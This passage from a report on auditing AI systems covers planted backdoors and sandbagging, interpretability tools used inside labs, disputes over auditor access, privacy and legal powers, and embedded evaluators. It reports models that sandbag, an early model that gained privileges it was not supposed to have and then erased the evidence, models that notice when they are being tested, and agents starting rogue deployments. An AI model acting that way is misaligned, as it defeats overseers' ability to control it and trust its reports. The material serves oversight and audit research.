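Planted behaviors could be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning tends to change a small and readable part of a model's activations. A tendency that develops gradually over months of training may leave fainter traces. The behaviors they planted also came from short descriptions, whereas a natural fault might not fit any simple description.

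Someone who plants a behavior can also train the model to hide it. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models could sandbag without writing out a plan. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might reveal this in its reasoning, or might resist attempts to restore its abilities.

Success rates on planted behaviors also depend heavily on how researchers plant them. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 percent for the hardest. Nobody knows which combination is closer to an ordinary commercial model, so an auditor can't use either figure as the chance of finding a real fault.

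In a few natural cases, researchers have been able to check the answer. During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began using it, often before the question contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples where someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This is good evidence that an NLA can help explain a natural fault, but the researchers already had a visible symptom. Finding a fault that hasn't yet shown itself is harder.

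### Backdoors that cannot be detected

A backdoor is a hidden rule that responds to a trigger, like Screener B's rule about the rowing club. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that even an auditor with the weights cannot detect some backdoors.

In their setting, a dishonest developer trains a classifier and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can make a slight change to an input and get the result they want. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *A* that a computer can run in a feasible time,

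|P(A flags an honest model) − P(A flags a backdoored model)| ≤ ε

where ε is so small that the test is practically useless. For one method of training simple networks, called random Fourier features, this holds even if the auditor has the complete network and all the training data. The developer follows the normal training procedure but secretly tampers with its random numbers. The proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem, known as continuous learning with errors, is too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve.

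The same work describes a different construction that uses a digital signature to add a backdoor to any classifier. The signature leaves an auditor who can only send queries with practically no chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor. An auditor with the weights might notice the extra components that check the signature.

These results mean that, if the cryptographic assumption is correct, no general method can use weights and training data to certify every model as free of backdoors. They don't show that every backdoor is undetectable. The proof for auditors with full access covers only particular kinds of simple network, so it doesn't establish that someone could hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model. An auditor might find the rowing-club rule, because its trigger is in plain English and it has no cryptographic protection. An accidental bias has no secret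 key either, because nobody designed it to be hidden.

Other evidence could expose an undetectable backdoor. The auditor might find the key among a developer's files, hear about it from an employee, or insist on supplying the random numbers used in training. The auditor might also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it, just as fine-tuning restored the abilities of the sandbagging models.

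### How laboratories use these tools

AI companies now use internal inspection to investigate their own models, both before release and after something goes wrong. One such tool, an NLA, described Claude Mythos Preview's false declaration about macros as a trick. Bazzani and Mossing cite another case, in which an early version of the same model found a way to gain privileges it wasn't supposed to have and then removed the evidence. NLAs described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. Researchers also applied NLAs to Claude Opus 4.8 during training, and in some cases the model seemed to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply had mentioned.

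Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't put into words. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while programming, NLA descriptions showed signs of this awareness in 16 percent of cases, though the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26 percent for a well-known set of programming problems and less than 1 percent for conversations with real users.

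Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these readings in two further ways. Making test questions more realistic generally reduced the signs of awareness, and steering the model toward or away from the idea that it was being tested raised or lowered them as expected. But the percentages are better for comparing tests than for measuring how often the model recognizes a test. The researchers examined 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the reply if any token showed awareness. In one test about blackmail, this method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

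The companies' research priorities have changed as well. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models toward solving practical safety problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favors work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

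Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors on live systems, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defense.

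## Deciding how much access to ask for

Probes and autoencoders need a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. In the hiring case, the employer may not have them either, because the developer holds the model. More access also puts the developer's trade secrets and applicants' privacy at greater risk, and it uses more of the auditor's limited budget. The auditor should therefore work out how much access the claim requires before negotiating.

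### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least that much, but they acknowledge that it won't always be sufficient, so the two positions are compatible. The two groups disagree about how much an auditor can establish from outputs alone, and how readily a company should have to provide more access.

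Cen and Alur prefer outputs because they come from the model under audit. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, depending on the developer's other choices, so inspecting any one of these can't establish how a particular model behaves. Black-box tests also don't depend on how a model works, so an auditor can reuse them after the developer rebuilds it. And they reveal little about the company's technology or data, which laws often protect.

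Casper and colleagues reply that auditors see outputs only for the inputs they think to try, and that no auditor can try every possible input. Black-box access also prevents the auditor from testing a filter separately from the model behind it.

White-box access can make the search for failures much faster. Suppose the auditor is looking for a hidden phrase of 20 tokens that raises an applicant's score. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million ways to change one token in the phrase. With black-box access, the auditor has to submit each variant to learn its effect. With white-box access, the auditor can use a single gradient calculation to roughly estimate the effects of all of them, then submit the most promising few hundred. An auditor without access to the model's gradients can sometimes develop the phrase using an open model's gradients and then try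 it on the closed model. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

The two papers also address different kinds of claims. Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's hiring law, which concerns pass rates, and they doubt that auditing those rates requires more than black-box access and a realistic set of applicants. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with rare failures, backdoors and abilities that a model shows only after fine-tuning.

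Cen and Alur themselves describe a case where outputs alone might not have been enough. Around 2017, Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts in its news feed. Its own data scientists didn't discover until 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking formula could have questioned the weighting much earlier.

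Each paper overstates its case in places. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to match a system's behavior in practice, but a company can fake the system's answers, and a model can behave differently when it detects a test. Casper and colleagues mostly survey what white-box methods make possible. Their survey doesn't show that an auditor with a fixed budget would find more by using those methods. In AuditBench, for example, the most successful tools didn't use activations.

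The dispute also has commercial stakes. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, and gave input-output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

### Varying access, data and computing power

Cen later helped test the question in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues that used neural networks as auditors. The size of each network represented the auditor's computing power. The researchers ran each combination of size, queries and access 64 times in each of three tasks.

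| Task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 4 to 100 per estimate |
| Detect answers swapped by the developer | 1,500 small classifiers | The same | 1 to 1,400 per model |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | Reply text, token probabilities, six hidden layers | 100 to 3,000 transcripts |

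Seeing a hidden layer means reading its activations.

#### Gaps between groups

As described earlier, more queries improved estimates of the gap between groups much more than more access did. A larger auditing network also reduced the average error, by 0.02 to 0.10. With 100 queries and a large network, the yes-or-no predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates. An auditor who only wants to compare men's and women's pass rates should therefore ask for more records before asking for weights.

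#### Swapped answers

In the second task, where a dishonest developer returned the model's response to a different input, the researchers measured success by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the auditor rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one.

Yes-or-no predictions alone were no better than guessing (an AUROC of about 0.50). Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer may have helped because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers discard.

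These gains add up to an average of only about 0.69, though that includes auditors with very few queries. The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In the experiments, the swap was hard to notice because it used a similar input that the model classified the other way with about the same confidence. Without that match in confidence, the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

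The simulated developer always gave the auditor the real activations for the swapped input. A more determined developer might invent activations that fit the original input, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer. The auditor could also compare the answers with the results applicants received, which requires no internal access.

#### Lies

The third task used conversations in which a user asked a language model whether a simple statement was true, such as whether Bishkek is a city. The model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The auditing network received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

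The table gives the average AUROC across the four language models for the largest auditing networks.

| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and the activations of one hidden layer did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no activations (0.92 against 0.90). Adding the other five layers helped little. A developer unwilling to release everything could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit by releasing the activations of one layer.

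That advice wouldn't suit every model. For Mistral's model, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave 0.88, better than the 0.85 from 100 transcripts with one layer. For Qwen's model, the larger set without hidden layers also gave 0.88, but 100 transcripts with one layer gave 0.98. An auditor who relies on tests of one model could therefore ask for too much or too little access to another.

When lies are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false even if its AUROC is 0.98. The bigger problem is the drop from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lie. In one of these tests, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge, and the model lied by choosing an answer it didn't believe. The detectors did no better than guessing on two of the three models tested (0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral). On this kind of lie, detection was worse with access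 to hidden layers than with only the text and token probabilities.

More training data didn't solve this. With access to all six layers, training on 3,000 transcripts instead of 100 lowered the average AUROC on new lies from about 0.70 to 0.67. The detectors may have partly learned to recognize the effect of being told to lie, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor looking for unprompted deception should test a detector on several kinds of lie before relying on it.

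#### What the experiments leave open

The first two tasks used small synthetic classifiers, and in the third the researchers trained detectors on lies that their instructions had produced. Another auditing method might also do better with the same resources, so the scores are achievable at a given level of access but may not be the highest possible. Real auditors would often do worse, because they rarely have thousands of replies already labeled as honest or deceptive.

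The experiments also cover only part of the access Casper and colleagues want. The auditing networks read activations but couldn't use gradients, fine-tune a model or look at its training data. The results support Cen and Alur on pass rates and Casper and colleagues on manipulated answers, but they don't show how much fine-tuning or documents would add.

When negotiating access with a developer that refuses to share activations, the auditor can accept more queries instead if the claim is about pass rates. For swapped answers, extra yes-or-no predictions don't help, so the auditor would need internal access or an independent source of results. For lies, extra transcripts make up for only part of the missing access.

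In the hiring case, the auditor might begin by asking for the logs, the uploaded files, the system prompt and permission to submit test applications. These are enough to measure pass rates and run paired tests. If the paired tests show an effect of sex, they refute the claim that the screener ignores it, and the auditor doesn't need the weights. If they show no effect, a request for activations is easier to justify, because the model might still use signs of sex that the auditor didn't think to change.

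### Giving access without handing over the model

Developers have good reason to protect their models' weights, since anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. But an auditor can use a model's internals without taking a copy.

#### Remote interfaces

A remote interface can provide the "de facto white-box" access described earlier. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor writes tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submits the tests to run on the real system.

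The interface has to limit what it returns, because activations can give away weights. In simplified form, a layer computes each of its outputs as

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ

where each *h* is an incoming activation and each *w* is a weight. An auditor who could read *y* and every *h* for one input would have one equation with *k* unknown weights. With *k* different enough inputs and exact readings, the auditor could solve for all of them. If *k* is 4,000, that takes only about 4,000 inputs. The developer can prevent this by returning the result of a probe instead of the raw numbers, or by releasing activations from one layer only. Casper and colleagues suggest that when a developer objects to a particular request, someone else should decide whether the objection is justified.

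#### On-site rooms and confidentiality terms

The auditor can also work inside the company, with fuller access but without being able to take files out. On-site inspection is common in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to inspect nuclear facilities. Researchers from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

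Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing from company mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files in an isolated environment and takes no part in decisions that the information could influence. A company could also lend auditors monitored laptops, or divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Brundage and colleagues also want these arrangements to protect the auditor, by preventing the company from watching the tests and preparing for the next round.

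Contracts can add nondisclosure terms and liability for leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that these terms could make auditors no riskier than a developer's own staff, who may be more likely to take secrets to a competitor because competitors try to hire them. They are less sure that developers could enforce the terms as effectively on outsiders as on staff without legal support.

#### Secure enclaves

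A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the questions, and the enclave releases only what both have agreed to.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with the UK's AI Safety Institute and staff from Anthropic. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the test used GPT-2, an open-source model from 2019, as a stand-in for Anthropic's model and took its questions from a public dataset, so neither side risked revealing anything secret.

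A later pilot used a commercial model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves on Google's cloud. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the evaluators' prompts or the model's responses.

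This makes some kinds of cheating harder, because a company can't tailor its answers to questions it never sees. But the evaluators still only sent prompts and read replies, so the pilot doesn't show that an enclave can support probes, steering or fine-tuning on a commercial model. An enclave alone also can't show that the model inside it is the one the public uses. OpenMined built the software and has an interest in its success, though the US standards institute NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect confidential data.

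### Privacy limits on logs

Logs are often the most useful evidence about a deployed system, but they contain other people's private information. The employer's 200,000 applications include addresses and work histories, and some mention illnesses or pregnancies. The applicants sent these details to get a job, and none of them agreed to let an auditor read them.

Cen and Alur note that EU regulators who handle personal data must follow principles of necessity and proportionality. A private auditor would do well to follow them too. To compare pass rates, the auditor needs each applicant's score, sex, race and job, but not the résumé. To check for misread résumés, the auditor needs the full files of only a random sample of applicants.

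Sometimes the auditor can analyze records without seeing them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot by the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against extremist content online. Without seeing the data, outside researchers studied which videos the French platform Dailymotion had shown users. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes a similar trial with a language model's training data. An outside evaluator used imitation data to prepare an analysis, which then ran on the private data to look for harmful material.

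An auditor who can ask unlimited questions may be able to work out a person's record without seeing it. Suppose 41 people applied for a job and their average score was 60, while the 40 who didn't attend a particular college averaged 60.5. The scores total 2,460 for all 41 and 2,420 for the 40, so the one applicant who did attend scored 40. The employer can refuse questions about small groups or add noise to the answers, but either measure makes it harder to find unfair treatment of a small group.

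Auditors who analyze data remotely can miss corrupted files and wrong labels. One compromise is to calculate rates remotely and let a few auditors read a small random sample on site under strict confidentiality terms.

### Who can demand access

Most outside auditors have only the access that a company agrees to give them. New York City's hiring law, for example, requires employers to commission an audit but doesn't specify how the auditor gets access to the hiring tool. A few laws do provide for access, mainly for regulators.

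#### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission has the broadest powers, but only over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says that Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate these models to check compliance and investigate systemic risks. Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* lists the article as applying from August 2, 2026. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

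More detailed rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover how providers must give access, how the Commission chooses experts and how it protects confidential information. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft allowed requests for model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model, as well as APIs and source code. That comes close to the white-box access Casper and colleagues call for, but an auditor hired by an employer can't use these powers.

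The hiring system falls under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. These require post-market monitoring, in which providers collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its life. National authorities can demand documentation and training data, but they can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other ways of checking have proved insufficient. This resembles Cen and Alur's approach of starting with less access and justifying each increase.

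The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply to hiring systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2, 2028. Until the rules apply, the Act doesn't require the employer's supplier to collect monitoring data, so an auditor can't assume the data exists.

#### The Digital Services Act

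According to Cen and Alur, the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, and gives some researchers special access to data and systems. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to 6 percent of their annual worldwide turnover. An employer's own application page is far too small for these rules to apply.

#### State laws and federal proposals in the United States

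California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes developers of frontier models report "critical safety incidents" to the state but gives outside auditors no right to inspect a model. Goyal and colleagues explain that the reporting duty covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behavior outside an evaluation, so the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger it.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't require them to give independent auditors access to their models either.

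Goyal and colleagues cite the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, among the proposals for audits of frontier AI companies. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023, which Congress never passed, would have been more relevant to the hiring case. It would have required companies to assess the automated systems they use for important decisions and report to the Federal Trade Commission each year.

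## Making the auditor independent

A company that controls an auditor's access may also choose the auditor, pay for the audit and decide what the public reads. An employer could hire an auditor known for lenient reports, limit the audit to men's and women's pass rates, and publish the result only if it looked good. The published result could then mislead readers about the screener even if every number in the audit were correct.

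### Questions a reader can check

Readers can't observe an auditor's state of mind, but they can ask about the terms of the work.

- Who chooses and pays the auditor? If the employer does, an auditor who reports bad news may lose next year's contract.
- Who sets the scope? The employer might ask about sex and leave out race.
- Who can end the arrangement, and would anyone outside find out?
- What can the auditor publish without permission? Without that right, a client can bury a bad result, as some employers in New York City may have done.
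- Who can redact the report, and can the auditor tell readers what kind of evidence is missing?
- What personal or financial ties does the auditor have to the company? These include shares, job offers and friendships, as well as free office space or computing credits.

Formal rules tend to cover only some of these questions. New York City's rules disqualify auditors who helped build, use or distribute the hiring tool, who work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that evaluators of the company's models shouldn't hold equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who meets that standard could still need the company's goodwill to get access the next year.

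### A trial with pollution auditors

Strong evidence that such terms matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must have their pollution audited every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year randomized trial there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, selected at random:

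1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They had technical staff from engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeat ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

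Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The old system's false reports therefore can't be explained simply by dishonest people going into auditing. The researchers introduced several changes as a package, so the trial doesn't show how much each one contributed. But the repeat readings alone would make regular cheating risky. If each reading has a 20 percent chance of a repeat, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has about an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked:

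1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A city could adapt this system for hiring audits. Employers would pay into a common fund, the city would assign the auditors, and a second auditor would recalculate the pass rates in a fifth of the audits.

The Gujarat approach would be harder to adapt for claims about a model's hidden aims, because nobody has an equivalent of the second pollution reading. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. If two evaluators disagreed about such a claim, a regulator couldn't tell from the disagreement alone which one was mistaken. The Gujarat plants were also legally required to undergo audits, whereas most AI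 companies can refuse them.

### Evaluators who work inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to some or most of its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Outside evaluators have often tested only a finished model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which an evaluator can't learn about by prompting the model. For example, prompting won't show whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model.

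In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16.

| Evaluator | Team and timing | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
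| METR at Anthropic | Six people; ongoing | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data; monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
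| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments, starting with one large training run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests; past transcripts; safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models it uses only internally |
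| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of interpretability researchers | Model internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within one of the preset categories. The categories limit what Anthropic can remove, but METR has to accept Anthropic's interpretation of them.

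#### Payment and support

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit will take no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and a workspace. Anthropic likewise gives METR's staff equipment and a place to work. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it probably doesn't need fees from the companies it evaluates. But it still needs their permission to see unreleased models.

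#### Talking to staff

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look, as a former engineer could with the rowing-club rule. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions under which Apollo can use such conversations. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

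Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If the logs are missing too and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that might exist only in its employees' memories.

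#### Settling disputes

Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so OpenAI's management can't hide a finding from it. But the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so an outside arbitrator would be more independent.

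OpenAI can also refuse requests for more access. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Readers could then tell whether Transluce ran a test and found nothing or was unable to run it.

#### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic also uses Accenture, a large consulting company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as evaluators. It gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish. Accenture also has a business interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to large businesses, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. Readers should know about the partnership before relying on Accenture's evaluations, though it doesn't show that the evaluations are wrong.

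### What these agreements cover

Most of this work concerns how companies train models and use them internally. Apollo is studying whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' control, and whether any did so during tests or internal use. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. Their findings could support a claim about a model OpenAI later releases, if the released version comes from the training they examined.

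An evaluator inside OpenAI could establish much less about a product built on the model, such as an employer's screener, because they wouldn't see the employer's system prompt, text extraction or cutoff. A clean report on the model's training therefore couldn't support the employer's claim that the screener treats groups alike. It could help support a claim that the screener has no hidden aims, which is hard for an auditor hired by the employer to test.

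Under its agreement, Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can publish results only about released models. If the internal model behaved worse, Transluce would report that to the board's committee but couldn't publish it.

OpenAI also influences what evaluators study. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its own rules, because the public can't exploit that information.

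### Companies that could leave without notice

In early 2026, METR tested a voluntary arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

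The companies had no right to approve the final report. But before approving the use of its non-public information, a company could have left silently for any reason. Four companies stayed, and readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and then left.

Undisclosed withdrawals can badly distort published audit results. Suppose ten employers each commission an audit of a screener, and four of the screeners fail. If three of the employers whose screeners failed withdraw before publication, readers see one failure in seven audits, a rate of 14 percent instead of 40.

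Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledges was subjective. METR also says its need for good working relationships affected the project. This was partly why it offered the silent exit, and why it objected only to fairly serious redactions. It also left out an unflattering claim in some cases, when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

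METR still found that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them very hard to stop. The terms therefore allowed serious criticism of the industry as a whole, but were much less suited to showing which company had the weakest safeguards.

Terms also vary between projects. In a later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

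### A conclusion without most of its evidence

In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers between August 12 and October 29. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

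METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to report this, and it included a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

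Readers have to take much of METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration on trust. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone are compatible with almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling of the rate. METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish, so outsiders can't fully check why most of its team settled on a twofold increase.

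Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. That is a better reason for redacting them than avoiding embarrassment, and it is also a safety reason if faster progress makes AI more dangerous. But outsiders can't judge whether this reason applies to each redaction without seeing what Anthropic removed.

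Anthropic had redaction rights but left some of METR's disagreements public. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of its report, it called a higher figure plausible, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

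The right to disclose that material was redacted is therefore valuable even when the evidence stays secret, because readers know to give the conclusion less weight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outsiders could then judge whether an evaluator did good work, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators.

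### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fits METR's location and perhaps its access, but not its authority. Bank examiners work for the government, so a bank can't remove them, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and suspects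 that similar rules would require METR to withdraw.

METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it can criticize the company, but it still lacks authority over it. Anthropic could end the arrangement after a damaging report, and METR could do little except tell the public. That would embarrass Anthropic, especially since its chief executive has called embedded evaluation the key step in verifying any commitment to slow AI development. Whether the risk of embarrassment is enough to stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement depends on what the company would lose by accepting METR's findings.

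Government examiners can lose their independence too. The US agency that stations examiners in the largest national banks gets most of its budget from fees on banks. These fees threaten independence less than an auditor's fee does, because a bank can't withhold them or choose another examiner. But examiners who work inside a bank for years can come to see things as its managers do. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks.

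Evaluators may also hope for jobs at the companies they assess. OpenAI's protocols address conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which typically restrict how soon someone can move between an evaluator and the company. Neither does much to reduce the influence of friendships, which are common in a small field where people change employers often.

### Criticism of OpenAI's program

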